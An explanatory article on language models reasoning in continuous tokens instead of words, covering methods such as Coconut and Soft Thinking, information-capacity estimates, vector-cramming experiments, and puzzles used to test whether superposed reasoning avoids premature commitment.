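# Reasoning in continuous tokens instead of words: the information-capacity and parallelism arguments for language models, and how they have been tested

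## What does a model feed back to itself when it reasons in continuous tokens?

A large language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. When the model reasons through a problem before answering, it normally does so in words, which it feeds back to itself in the same way. When it reasons in continuous tokens, it feeds back a vector instead of a word. This vector is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and it may represent a blend of several words or not correspond to any word.

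Much of the present work descends from Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced at Meta in December 2024 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut feeds the model's last internal vector back to it as input. In May 2025, two other groups proposed feeding back a weighted average of word vectors. Zhang, He and colleagues used existing models without further training in *Soft Thinking*, while Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues trained models for it in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* and called the method CoT2.

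The capacity argument for reasoning in continuous tokens is that a vector can carry far more information from one step to the next than the choice of a single word can. The parallelism argument is that a vector can blend several options, so the model can keep several lines of reasoning going at once instead of committing to one by choosing a word. Both arguments depend on exactly what the model passes from one step to the next.

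### One ordinary step

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of v tokens, where v is 32,000 for Llama 2 and 200,019 for GPT-4o (*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, 2025). Each token i has an embedding eᵢ, a vector of d numbers, learned in training, that represents the token at the model's input. For the smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which has 8 billion parameters, d is 4,096 and v is about 128,000.

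The embeddings of the text so far enter a stack of transformer layers, 32 of them in that model. At each position in the text, a layer computes an update from the vector there and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the update to what was there before. The vector that leaves the last layer at the latest position is the hidden state h. To get a prediction out of h, the model multiplies it by an output matrix W with one row per token, which yields one score ℓᵢ, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

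pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

A low temperature τ concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. Sampling draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is what sampling becomes as τ approaches zero. With either method, the embedding of the chosen token is the input to the first layer at the next step.

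So the model reduces the hidden state and all the probabilities to one token. Later positions can still use the intermediate vectors that the layers computed at this step, but only the token goes through all the layers again, starting from the first.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the name "chain of thought" for a series of intermediate reasoning steps, which they elicited by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Many later models are trained to produce such steps without examples. When each step is a single token that the model selects and then takes as input, this is called discrete chain-of-thought, or discrete CoT. A trace is one complete run of discrete CoT, ending in an answer.

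### Using more than one trace

Because sampling is random, the same question can produce different traces and different answers. The two standard ways of using this variation are easy to confuse.

The first is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a replacement for greedy decoding. The method samples several traces, discards the reasoning, and takes the most common final answer. If five traces end in 7, 7, 12, 7 and 9, the answer is 7. This should work because correct traces tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistaken traces tend to reach different answers. The vote needs comparable answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not work for essays without modification. The accuracy of a vote over k traces is called maj@k.

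Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for programming problems, where a set of tests can check each sample. Their way of estimating it is to draw n samples, with n at least k, count the correct ones c, and compute what share of all possible groups of k would contain a correct one:

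pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct sample, so the estimate is 0.5. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives 0.44 and is biased. The final score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

Pass@k measures how often at least one of k samples is correct, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, amounts to letting an oracle pick the best sample. A user without the tests or the right answer has no such oracle but can still take a majority vote, so maj@k measures a method that can be used in practice.

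### The same step in three versions

Take a model with a vocabulary of three tokens, "left", "right" and "back", and embeddings of two numbers each. Partway through a route-finding problem, its layers produce the hidden state h = (2, 1). Suppose the output matrix W reuses the embedding table, an arrangement known as tied embeddings. Each logit is then the dot product of h and a token's embedding, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are as follows.

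| Token | Embedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.727 |
| right | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.268 |
| back | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.005 |

In discrete CoT, the sampler draws one of the three tokens, so the next input is (1, 0) about 73% of the time, (0, 1) about 27% of the time, and (−1, −1) about 0.5% of the time. If it draws "left", the next input is the same as if the model had been certain of "left".

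The second version skips the draw and averages the embeddings, each weighted by its probability:

z = Σ pᵢeᵢ = 0.727 × (1, 0) + 0.268 × (0, 1) + 0.005 × (−1, −1) ≈ (0.72, 0.26)

This vector z is a soft token. It is closer to "left" than to "right" but equals neither. It is also the average of the embeddings the sampler would have fed in over many draws, and Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, prove that no other vector has a smaller expected squared distance from the embedding of the sampled token. Implementations usually drop the least probable tokens first. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, keep the most probable tokens until they have 30 or have covered 95 percent of the probability, then rescale the kept probabilities to sum to one. In the example, this rule removes "back" and moves the soft token slightly, to (0.73, 0.27).

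The third version skips the softmax and feeds the vector h = (2, 1) straight back in as the next input. This is a hidden-state thought, the kind Coconut uses, and it requires only that hidden states and embeddings have the same number of dimensions. "Continuous token" covers both soft tokens and hidden-state thoughts. Hao and colleagues call the hidden state they feed back a "continuous thought", and Zhang and colleagues use "concept token" for the list of probabilities from which they build the average.

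Temperature affects each version differently. Lowering it to 0.5 makes the sampler draw "left" 88 times in 100 and moves the soft token to (0.88, 0.12). Raising it to 2 moves the soft token to (0.54, 0.31). As the temperature approaches zero, the soft token becomes (1, 0), the embedding of "left", and the soft-token version becomes greedy decoding. The hidden-state thought stays at (2, 1) at every temperature. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* that Coconut bypasses both the softmax and the temperature.

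In all three, each continuous token requires a full pass through the model's layers, as each word does, so these methods can save computation only by using fewer steps.

### Inside and outside the hull

When plotted, the three embeddings are the corners of a triangle. Averaging them with nonnegative weights that sum to one always gives a point inside the triangle or on its edge. The soft token (0.72, 0.26) is inside, but the hidden state (2, 1) is outside and can't be produced by any such weights, because its first coordinate is 2 and no embedding has a first coordinate above 1.

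With more tokens and more dimensions, the triangle becomes the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest convex set that contains them all. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) compares the methods in these terms. Discrete CoT can feed in only the v token embeddings, a soft token can be anywhere in their hull, and a hidden-state thought can be anywhere in the d-dimensional space.

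Real hidden states lie far outside the set of possible averages of input embeddings. Their length alone is often enough to show this, because an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. Su, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, measured a mean length of about 45 for the last-layer hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, against about 3 for its input embeddings. *Fill the GAP* (2026) reports a much larger gap in a 7-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. Its fed-back states are about 290 times as long as the text embeddings, even after the normalisation that follows the last layer. Hidden states grow this long because each layer adds its update to the same vector.

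Rescaling would fix the length but not the direction. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states with input embeddings in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found them clearly separate, with different means and variances. This is a little surprising, because Llama models of that size tie their input and output embedding matrices, which might be expected to keep the two sets of vectors in roughly the same region. But ordinary training only requires h to give the right next token a high score, not to resemble an embedding, and the first layer has had only embeddings as input. According to Zhang and colleagues, models above about 7 billion parameters typically do not tie the two matrices, so they lack even that link. Zhang and colleagues give this as their main reason for preferring averages to raw hidden states in large models.

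Staying inside the convex hull of the token embeddings keeps a soft token from being wildly out of scale, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. Liu and colleagues remark that the region where real embeddings lie may not be convex, in which case an average of real embeddings can still be far from anything the model saw in training. For example, there is no word halfway between "left" and "right". Zhang and colleagues likewise accept that soft tokens are unfamiliar inputs, and that a long run of them can make the output collapse into repetition.

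Some designs blend a hidden state with a soft token. Liu and colleagues feed back αh + (1 − α)z, where h is the hidden state, z is the soft token and α is set to 0.6. They prove that the blend is at most α times as far from the hull as h is. In the toy model, h lies 1.41 from the triangle and the blend, at (1.49, 0.71), lies 0.84 from it, just within the bound.

### Returning to words

Users need answers in words, so all of these methods use continuous tokens only during a reasoning phase and then return to picking ordinary tokens. The continuous tokens stay in the context, and the answer depends on them just as it would on a written chain of thought. The methods differ in how they end the reasoning phase.

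Coconut places one special marker after the question to open the continuous phase and another to close it. Hao and colleagues tried placing the closing marker either after a fixed number of steps or by using a small classifier on each hidden state to decide whether to stop. They found that both worked about equally well and kept the fixed number because it was simpler. In its basic form, CoT2 also has a fixed length, with m − 1 continuous tokens followed by one discrete token for the answer.

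Soft tokens allow a more natural rule for ending the phase, since the model computes a full set of probabilities at every step anyway. In Soft Thinking, the phase ends when the most probable token is the end-of-thinking marker that the model already uses in discrete CoT. Zhang and colleagues add a second rule, Cold Stop, to guard against the collapse into repetition. It tracks the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are and is zero when one token has all the probability. If the entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of steps in a row, the program inserts the end marker.

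Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, go further and train a model to produce both markers as ordinary tokens. The model can then enter and leave hidden-state reasoning in the middle of a written chain of thought, or never enter it. They require a minimum number of hidden-state steps each time the model enters, because without one the trained model left after a single step.

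### Why the plain chain is deterministic

Over a thousand runs of the toy step, discrete CoT gives a mixture of inputs, while the soft-token version gives (0.72, 0.26) every time. The probabilities depend only on the prompt and the earlier soft tokens, and they determine the next soft token, so the whole chain is a function of the prompt, as Butt and colleagues put it. Changing the temperature yields a different chain, but that chain is also the same on every run. Yang and colleagues note that the preceding text likewise fixes the vector fed back in hidden-state reasoning. With both methods, randomness enters only when the model returns to words.

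A plain soft-token model reasons deterministically, which is a problem for methods that rely on variety. If the model generates 40 traces for a question, all 40 contain the same reasoning, so voting over them can reflect only differences in how the answer itself was sampled. Reinforcement learning usually samples many traces for one question and makes the choices in the successful ones more probable, but a deterministic chain contains no choices to adjust.

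To restore randomness, Butt and colleagues add noise to each soft token, about a third as large as a typical embedding. Gozeten and colleagues instead draw K tokens at each step and feed back the average of their embeddings, which they call multi-token sampling. With K = 2 in the toy model, the next input is (1, 0) when both draws are "left" and (0.5, 0.5) when one is "left" and the other "right". With K = 1, the method is the same as discrete CoT, and as K grows, the average approaches the plain soft token.

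## How much information can one reasoning step carry?

In the route-finding example, the sampler picks one of three tokens, and its pick conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a choice among v equally likely tokens conveys log₂ v bits. When some tokens are likelier than others, a sampled token conveys less on average. That average is the entropy of the softmax probabilities,

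H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which comes to 0.88 bits in the example.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the ceiling rises to about 17 bits per token. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, as many as about 3,860 tokens at that ceiling. Gozeten and colleagues compare the two more cautiously, saying that a token sampled from a vocabulary of size v carries at most log₂ v bits, while a d-dimensional embedding can store on the order of d bits. This estimate makes capacity proportional to the number of dimensions, without assuming that all 16 bits of every number are usable.

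The argument reached a wide audience through *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain adds "neuralese" to its model's written reasoning in March 2027. Neuralese consists of vectors that the model passes from its late layers back to its early ones. *AI 2027* compares a model without neuralese to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep taking notes. It calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, about the size of a single 16-bit number, and concludes that neuralese could transmit over 1,000 times more information. It also guesses that leading companies had not adopted neuralese because the gain in performance was small compared with the loss of efficiency in training, where an ordinary model can process all the tokens of a known text at once.

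One continuous token often replaces a written step of several words, so it is fairer to compare whole chains, as Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) do in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. A written chain of N tokens from a vocabulary of size v carries at most N log₂ v bits. A continuous chain of T steps, with g vectors per step, d numbers per vector and B_eff reliable bits per number, carries at most T·g·d·B_eff bits. Suppose six vectors of 4,096 numbers replace six written steps of ten tokens each. The written steps carry at most about 1,020 bits, and the vectors can carry more than that if each number holds just 0.05 reliable bits. The capacity argument therefore requires far fewer than 16 usable bits per number. But Chen, Leong and colleagues warn that the extra capacity may hold noise or spurious correlations instead of reasoning.

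### How many options fit in one vector?

The number of bits a vector can reliably carry depends on how much noise it can tolerate before the model misreads it. Gozeten and colleagues use this to derive a limit for the case relevant to the parallelism argument, where the vector is a weighted average of B token embeddings and the model has to recover which B tokens were averaged.

If we scale the embeddings so that none is longer than 1, no average of them is longer than 1 either, so every mixture lies in a ball of radius 1 around the origin. Suppose the model still recovers the right set of tokens when noise moves a mixture by any distance up to δ. Then balls of radius δ around the mixtures cannot overlap, because a point inside two of them would have to decode to two different sets. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + δ.

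There is one small ball for each possible set of B tokens, which makes C(v, B) balls. In d dimensions, volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + δ)/δ)ᵈ small ones:

C(v, B) ≤ ((1 + δ)/δ)ᵈ

Taking logarithms gives the smallest width that could work:

d ≥ log C(v, B) / log((1 + δ)/δ)

Because C(v, B) is at least (v/B)ᴮ, and (1 + δ)/δ is at most 2/δ when δ ≤ 1, the width must be at least B log(v/B) / log(2/δ). For a fixed δ, this bound is on the order of B log(v/B).

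Picking out one set of eight tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 110 bits. With δ = 0.1, each dimension supplies at most log₂ 11, or 3.46, bits, so the vector needs at least 32 dimensions. (The simplified formula gives a weaker requirement of 24.) Sixteen tokens take about 206 bits and at least 60 dimensions. A vector of 4,096 dimensions meets this requirement even with more than 2,000 tokens in the mixture. If the limit matters at all, it matters in models whose vectors have only a few dozen dimensions, like the ones in which Gozeten and colleagues varied B and d together.

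A model must satisfy the bound to tell mixtures apart, but satisfying it isn't enough. Even with enough dimensions, a model may have learned embeddings whose mixtures lie too close together, or it may have no way to decode them. The bound also counts sets and ignores weights, so it treats a mixture of 70% "left" and 30% "right" the same as the reverse. A model that has to tell those two apart needs more capacity.

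The volume argument applies to any set of messages, not just mixtures of tokens. At δ = 0.1, a vector of 4,096 numbers can carry at most about 14,170 bits, roughly a fifth of its raw storage. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a paper on models that exchange hidden states, instead assumes that a hidden state combines d independent directions of meaning, each positive, negative or absent. That allows 3ᵈ different states, or 1.58 bits per dimension. Reproducing one such state in text without loss would take at least 383 tokens at Llama's dimensions. However, the proof only counts possible states, and it doesn't show that real hidden states take on all 3ᵈ combinations or that reasoning requires them to.

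### Measuring the capacity of a vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can reproduce from a single input vector. They put one vector in front of a text and trained only that vector, for up to 5,000 steps, until the model predicted the text. Each text needed its own training run, which took 10 to 20 minutes for the larger models. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from old books with 99% accuracy from one vector of 4,096 numbers.

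A language model can predict much of a book without the vector, so the token count overstates what the vector contributes. For strings of random words, the length fell to 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured the information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's total uncertainty about the text. The gain was about 4,870 bits for the books, 4,770 for fan fiction newer than the model, and 4,540 for random words. This hardly changed with the kind of text, so it looks like a limit of the vector and the model that decodes it.

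The information gained from a vector depends heavily on the model that receives it. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both take vectors of 2,048 numbers, but the gain was 793 bits for Pythia, the older model, and 2,120 bits for Llama.

The estimates for a vector of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 are as follows.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per number | Bits per vector | Equivalent in tokens at 17 bits |
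|---|---|---|---|
| Raw 16-bit storage | 16 | 65,536 | 3,860 |
| Packing limit at δ = 0.1 | 3.46 | 14,170 | 835 |
| Three values per direction | 1.58 | 6,490 | 383 |
| Gain that Kuratov and colleagues measured | 1.19 | 4,870 | 287 |

The last row gives 287 tokens instead of 1,568 because it counts each token at the full 17 bits. For Llama-3.1-8B, a token of ordinary prose carries only about 3 bits on average. By that measure, the vector carries more than 1,000 times as much as a word, so the *AI 2027* figure is about right for storage.

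Storage capacity is a generous measure of what one reasoning step can carry, because Kuratov and colleagues found each vector through a long search that used the text it had to reproduce, whereas a reasoning model has to produce its vector in a single pass. According to their survey of earlier work, encoders that produce vectors directly rarely get beyond 10 tokens per vector without loss. The search could also find several vectors for the same text that lay far apart. In every case they examined, at least some weighted averages of two vectors that each reproduced a text perfectly produced errors, so averaging may not be a reliable way to combine densely packed vectors.

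Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that vectors could meet the 99% threshold and still fail to reproduce the text. Kuratov and colleagues' test supplies the correct preceding text before each prediction, so one mistake doesn't affect later predictions. When Tarasov and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B continue from its own output, vectors that scored 99.1% on the original test reproduced only 0.4% of the text, because errors in the first or second token led to errors in the rest. They then lengthened the text one token at a time, continuing only after a perfect reproduction, and still reached 1,438 tokens on average.

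The vector does store the text, but it impairs the model on other tasks. When the vector was placed in front of the complete original text, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, and performance on tasks that required the model to generate an answer collapsed almost entirely. Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in one subset of layers at a time and traced the damage to the early layers. They conclude that such a vector steers the model into reciting a text without giving it content that it can use flexibly.

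This is a harsh test because the search didn't reward vectors for being useful. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, trained for usefulness directly. Their encoder turns web-search results into a few continuous tokens, and they trained it so that a frozen agent would choose the same next action as it would after reading the full results. The agent used 70 to 89% fewer tokens and answered more questions correctly across four datasets. An ordinary model can evidently use information from continuous tokens trained for that purpose. However, a search result gives the agent new information, while a reasoning step is made entirely from what the model already has.

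### What does choosing a word cut off?

Because a plain soft token or hidden-state thought is deterministic, it adds no information about the problem in the strict sense of information theory. A sampled token does contain fresh bits, but they come from the sampler's random choice and are no more informative about the problem. (The randomness can still be useful: *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that it helps with approximate counting.)

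A reasoning step provides later steps with the result of a computation. The question "What is 17 × 23?" already determines the answer, 391, but a model that has 391 in its context doesn't have to multiply again. The capacity argument makes sense only as a claim that a vector can pass on more results of earlier computation than a word can.

Much of that work still reaches later steps, because attention can read the vectors at earlier positions. The dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* imply that the 8-billion-parameter model keeps 65,536 numbers per position for later attention, 16 times as many as a hidden state contains. *AI 2027* acknowledges this in the passage that makes the capacity argument, noting that only information going from later layers back to earlier ones has to pass through tokens.

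Suppose a 32-layer model works out an intermediate result in layer 20. At the next position, layers 21 to 32 can read the result through attention, but layers 1 to 20 can't. If the next part of the problem needs 25 layers of work on that result, the model has to output the result as a token, after which all 32 layers can use it. There is no layer above layer 32, so later positions can read its final hidden state only through the token.

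On this view, a narrow channel mainly limits depth, the number of operations that can depend on one another in sequence. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, estimates about 470 serial operations in one pass through Qwen3-235B, a large open model with 94 layers. A commenter on the post adds that hidden computation can already span a whole written trace through attention, but must stay shallow unless it loops through the text.

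Theory supports this picture but doesn't establish where real models reach the limit. In 2024 Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer with L layers fails to apply L functions in sequence if the prompt is long enough relative to its attention bandwidth, which is the number of attention heads times the numbers per head times the bits per number. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) calculates the required prompt length as the bandwidth raised to the power 2⁴ᴸ. For a single layer with a bandwidth of 65,536 bits, that is 2²⁵⁶ tokens, more than any model will ever read. The paper still adopts serial depth as a hypothesis about why written reasoning helps at ordinary prompt lengths.

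Reasoning in words does overcome the depth limit, but it takes more steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) studies an idealised model in which only a limited amount of information, the bandwidth, can pass from one part of the input to another. With enough written tokens, a constant bandwidth is enough to solve any problem that a computer can decide. But for some simple problems, such as finding the majority value in a list or checking whether a path connects two points in a graph, the number of reasoning tokens has to grow at least in proportion to the input. More bandwidth could in principle shorten the reasoning.

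The narrow channel may also discard little of value. The Aether post raises the possibility that the vocabulary divides the space of vectors into just the categories that matter, and that early layers work better when they don't have to deal with everything accumulated by the end of the previous pass. It answers, paraphrasing the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best language for a machine consisted of tokens for the noises that human mouths make. Both arguments rest on plausibility.

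### Noise and training

Discarding detail can also discard errors. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, consider disturbances that shift the logits slightly without changing which token comes first. A model that always takes the top token then feeds back exactly the embedding it would have fed back without the disturbance. A hidden-state thought passes the disturbance on. If each step adds noise with variance σ² in each dimension and multiplies existing errors by L, the expected squared error after M steps is

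dσ² (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

With L = 1.1, fifty steps multiply the noise of a single step by about 65,600. With L = 0.9, the total levels off at 5.3 times that of a single step. Error does accumulate even in stable systems, as Zou and colleagues say, but when L is below 1 it accumulates only up to a limit.

Their guarantee for discrete CoT is also limited, by definition, to noise too small to change the chosen token, and one wrong digit can ruin a calculation. Still, the mechanism is a plausible reason why Coconut scored lower than discrete CoT (34.1% versus 42.9%) on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

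A model must also learn to put something useful in the vector. Chen, Leong and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on arithmetic problems and rewarded it only for predicting the final answer. The model did no better with continuous tokens than when it answered immediately. The training signal was concentrated on the first continuous token and faded over the next five, and the hidden states drifted away from the region where the model represents written reasoning.

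Accuracy recovered substantially when they also used the written steps as training targets. Forcing a vector to lie close to the encoding of a written step tended to reduce what it could hold, while requiring only that a decoder could recover the step from the vector preserved more. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the written steps from the frozen vectors of different models, and found that models were more accurate when the decoder could recover more of the steps. This is only a correlation, and the test measures only reasoning that can be written down. It would miss any richer content that words can't express, which vectors should be able to hold if the capacity argument is right.

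### Successive tokens and alternative tokens

The cramming experiments put one long text of 1,568 successive tokens into a single vector. Packing tokens this way shortens a single line of reasoning. The parallelism argument requires using the same capacity to hold several alternative tokens for the same position, which keeps several lines of reasoning open.

Numbers are a simple case of packing several tokens into one, since a model normally writes a long number as several tokens. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), a single continuous token stores a whole intermediate result. Its vector has ten positions for each digit of the number, with a 1 in the position that matches the digit's value. The method worked less well on problems where the tokens had to store larger numbers.

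*SuperThoughts* (Xiong, Garg and colleagues, 2026) processes ordinary reasoning text two tokens at a time. A small network fuses the embeddings of two consecutive tokens into one input vector. At each step, the main model uses this vector to predict the next token, and a small added module predicts the one after that. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B processed tokens in pairs throughout, its average chain on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 494 steps to 230, but its accuracy fell from 72.4% to 55.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 72.4%.

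Two tokens carry at most about 34 bits, so a lack of room can't explain the drop. Xiong and colleagues think that one step may not provide enough computation to predict two difficult tokens. The results of their remedy support this. When the small module's confidence is low, the system rejects its prediction, and the main model predicts that token in the next step. With this fallback, the smaller model scored 73.0% with 315 steps. It still read fused pairs wherever the module's confidence was high, so the difficulty seems to have been in predicting two tokens at once rather than in reading them. Across models and tests, the chains became about 20 to 30% shorter, and accuracy usually fell by a point or two.

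*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) packs longer spans into one reasoning step. It gives each position in a span its own weight and adds up the weights for each token. For example, suppose the three positions in "3 + 3" have weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The token "3" receives 4/7 + 1/7 = 5/7, and "+" receives 2/7. Only the first and third positions add up to 5/7, so a decoder can recover the order exactly. With equal weights, "3 + 3" would have the same encoding as "3 3 +".

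They prove that this works whenever no two different sets of positions have the same total weight. Some shrinking sequences fail this condition. For example, if each weight is about 0.618 times the one before, the first equals the sum of the second and third, and some spans become indistinguishable. The proof also assumes exact numbers. If the weights halve at each position, the twentieth token in a span has a weight of about one millionth, which a trained network probably couldn't reproduce. Suleymanzade and colleagues tested MUX on mathematical problems with 32 combinations of model, training data and test set, and it was the best of the continuous methods in all of them.

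The target for "3 + 3" puts 71% of the weight on "3" and 29% on "+". A soft token with the same weights would mean that the next token is probably "3" but might be "+". The vector alone doesn't determine which reading is right, so the model has to learn one from its training. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that their packed tokens can also represent alternatives, with one token holding all the points a search has reached so far.

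Storing eight successive tokens takes nearly the same amount of information as storing a set of eight alternative tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the sequence needs about 125 bits and the set about 110, because the set doesn't record order. The work that follows differs much more, since the model has to advance eight lines of reasoning in a single pass if it stored alternatives, but only one if it stored a sequence.

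## What is lost by choosing one word at each step?

Advancing eight lines of reasoning at once is worthwhile only if picking one early does harm, which happens when a model has to pick before it can tell which line is right. The sampled token then fixes one branch, later steps build on it, and an early mistake carries through to the answer. *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of hard topological puzzles, lists this error type as "premature commitment", in which the model makes a provably wrong move and continues down that path for several steps, whether or not it eventually turns back.

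### A puzzle that only the last number settles

Gozeten and colleagues study the problem with a task called Minimum Non-Negative Sum (MNNS). The model must give each number in a list a plus or minus sign so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For the list 2, 1, 4, the signs can be chosen in eight ways, and the best total is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. A model that solves the task step by step writes the running total after each number, so the correct trace is −2, −3, 1.

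At the first step, the model must write either 2 or −2, and it cannot tell from the number 2 alone which is right. If the list were 2, 3, 4, the right trace would be 2, 5, 1, which starts with the opposite sign. The model has the whole list in its input and could solve the puzzle before writing anything, but then it would not need the written steps. A rule such as staying close to zero also fails, because the right trace moves from −2 to −3 when it could have moved to −1. Once the model has written 2, the best total it can still reach is 5. A model that picks the first two signs at random and always gets the last one right will find the answer a quarter of the time.

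A continuous token lets the model delay the choice. Each running total is a token with its own embedding, so the model can feed back an average of the embeddings of several totals. Gozeten and colleagues train models to do this, using a budget B for the number of traces superposed in the training targets. With B = 2, they keep the two traces whose final totals are closest to zero, which in this example are (−2, −3, 1) and (2, 3, −1).

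| Training target | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete CoT (B = 1) | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Two traces (B = 2) | 2 and −2 | 3 and −3 | 1 |
| All traces (B = 8) | 2 and −2 | −3, −1, 1 and 3 | 1 |

With the full budget, the model makes no choice until the last step. That step is demanding because the model has to add 4 to each of four totals, subtract 4 from each, and pick the smallest non-negative result of the eight. MNNS also suits superposition unusually well, because the later steps need only the running total of the earlier ones, while a half-finished proof has no such short summary.

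### Snowballing errors and missing foresight

Critics of next-token prediction often argue that small errors multiply. Suppose only one sequence of L tokens is right, and the model gets each token wrong with probability ε. The chance of getting the whole sequence right is then about

(1 − ε)ᴸ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 200 tokens in an answer are correct is 0.99^200, or about 13%. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) call this accumulation of errors the snowballing error. The formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected. They point out that a model might have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out, in which case a program that checks for errors and backtracks could still recover the plan.

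Bachmann and Nagarajan are more worried about a failure that happens in training. Models usually learn by teacher forcing, predicting each token of a known solution from all the correct earlier tokens. They tested this on "path-star" graphs, in which d arms of equal length extend from a start node and the goal is at the end of one arm. The prompt lists the edges in random order and names the start and goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. Working backwards from the goal is easy, since only one edge leads into each node.

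Teacher forcing makes this solution hard to learn. Once the model has the first node of the correct arm as input, it can find each later node by looking up the edge that leaves the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Only the first node requires looking ahead, so the model has to learn the whole backward search from that single token, without any credit for getting part of it right.

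Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about one time in d, no better than picking one of the d arms at random. When given the first node of a random arm, most of the models followed that arm to its end almost every time. Training on the reversed path, from goal to start, let even models trained from scratch solve the task. The networks could therefore represent the solution, but the usual training had kept them from learning it.

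Superposition would help with part of the snowballing problem. If the model can't tell which of two branches is right, a mixture keeps both, and a bad guess no longer ruins the answer. Errors of calculation are another matter. If each step moves 1% of the weight in a mixture from correct totals to wrong ones, then after 200 steps only 13% of the weight is still on correct totals, just as in the formula above. (The right answer may still come out on top if the wrong weight is spread thinly.)

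Using a soft token would not by itself fix the lack of foresight. Suppose a model trained on path-star graphs gives all d first nodes the same probability. Its soft token then contains every arm, but the model has not been trained to advance a mixture or work out which arm led to the goal. The fix is to change the training targets. In MNNS with the full budget, the first target is the mixture of 2 and −2, which the model can produce from the first number alone. Reversing the path also removes the need for foresight, and it works with ordinary tokens.

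Gozeten and colleagues link their discrete model's need for several attempts at MNNS to snowballing. But their lists have four numbers, and with an error rate of 1% per step, only about 4% of four-step attempts would contain an error. The discrete model failed considerably more often than that, so the more likely explanation seems to be that the first step requires foresight.

### Exploring in words

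A discrete model can write down every alternative instead of following a single branch. For the list 2, 1, 4, that means 14 running totals instead of three. For ten numbers it means 2,046, or fewer if some of them coincide. Words can therefore express the same search at greater length, and the parallelism argument is about that extra length.

Other methods explore alternatives outside a single trace. In tree search, a separate program gets several possible next steps from the model, scores the partial solutions and extends the most promising ones. With self-consistency, a wrong first sign in one trace doesn't affect the others. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning can also revise their work within a single trace, using phrases such as "wait" or "let me check".

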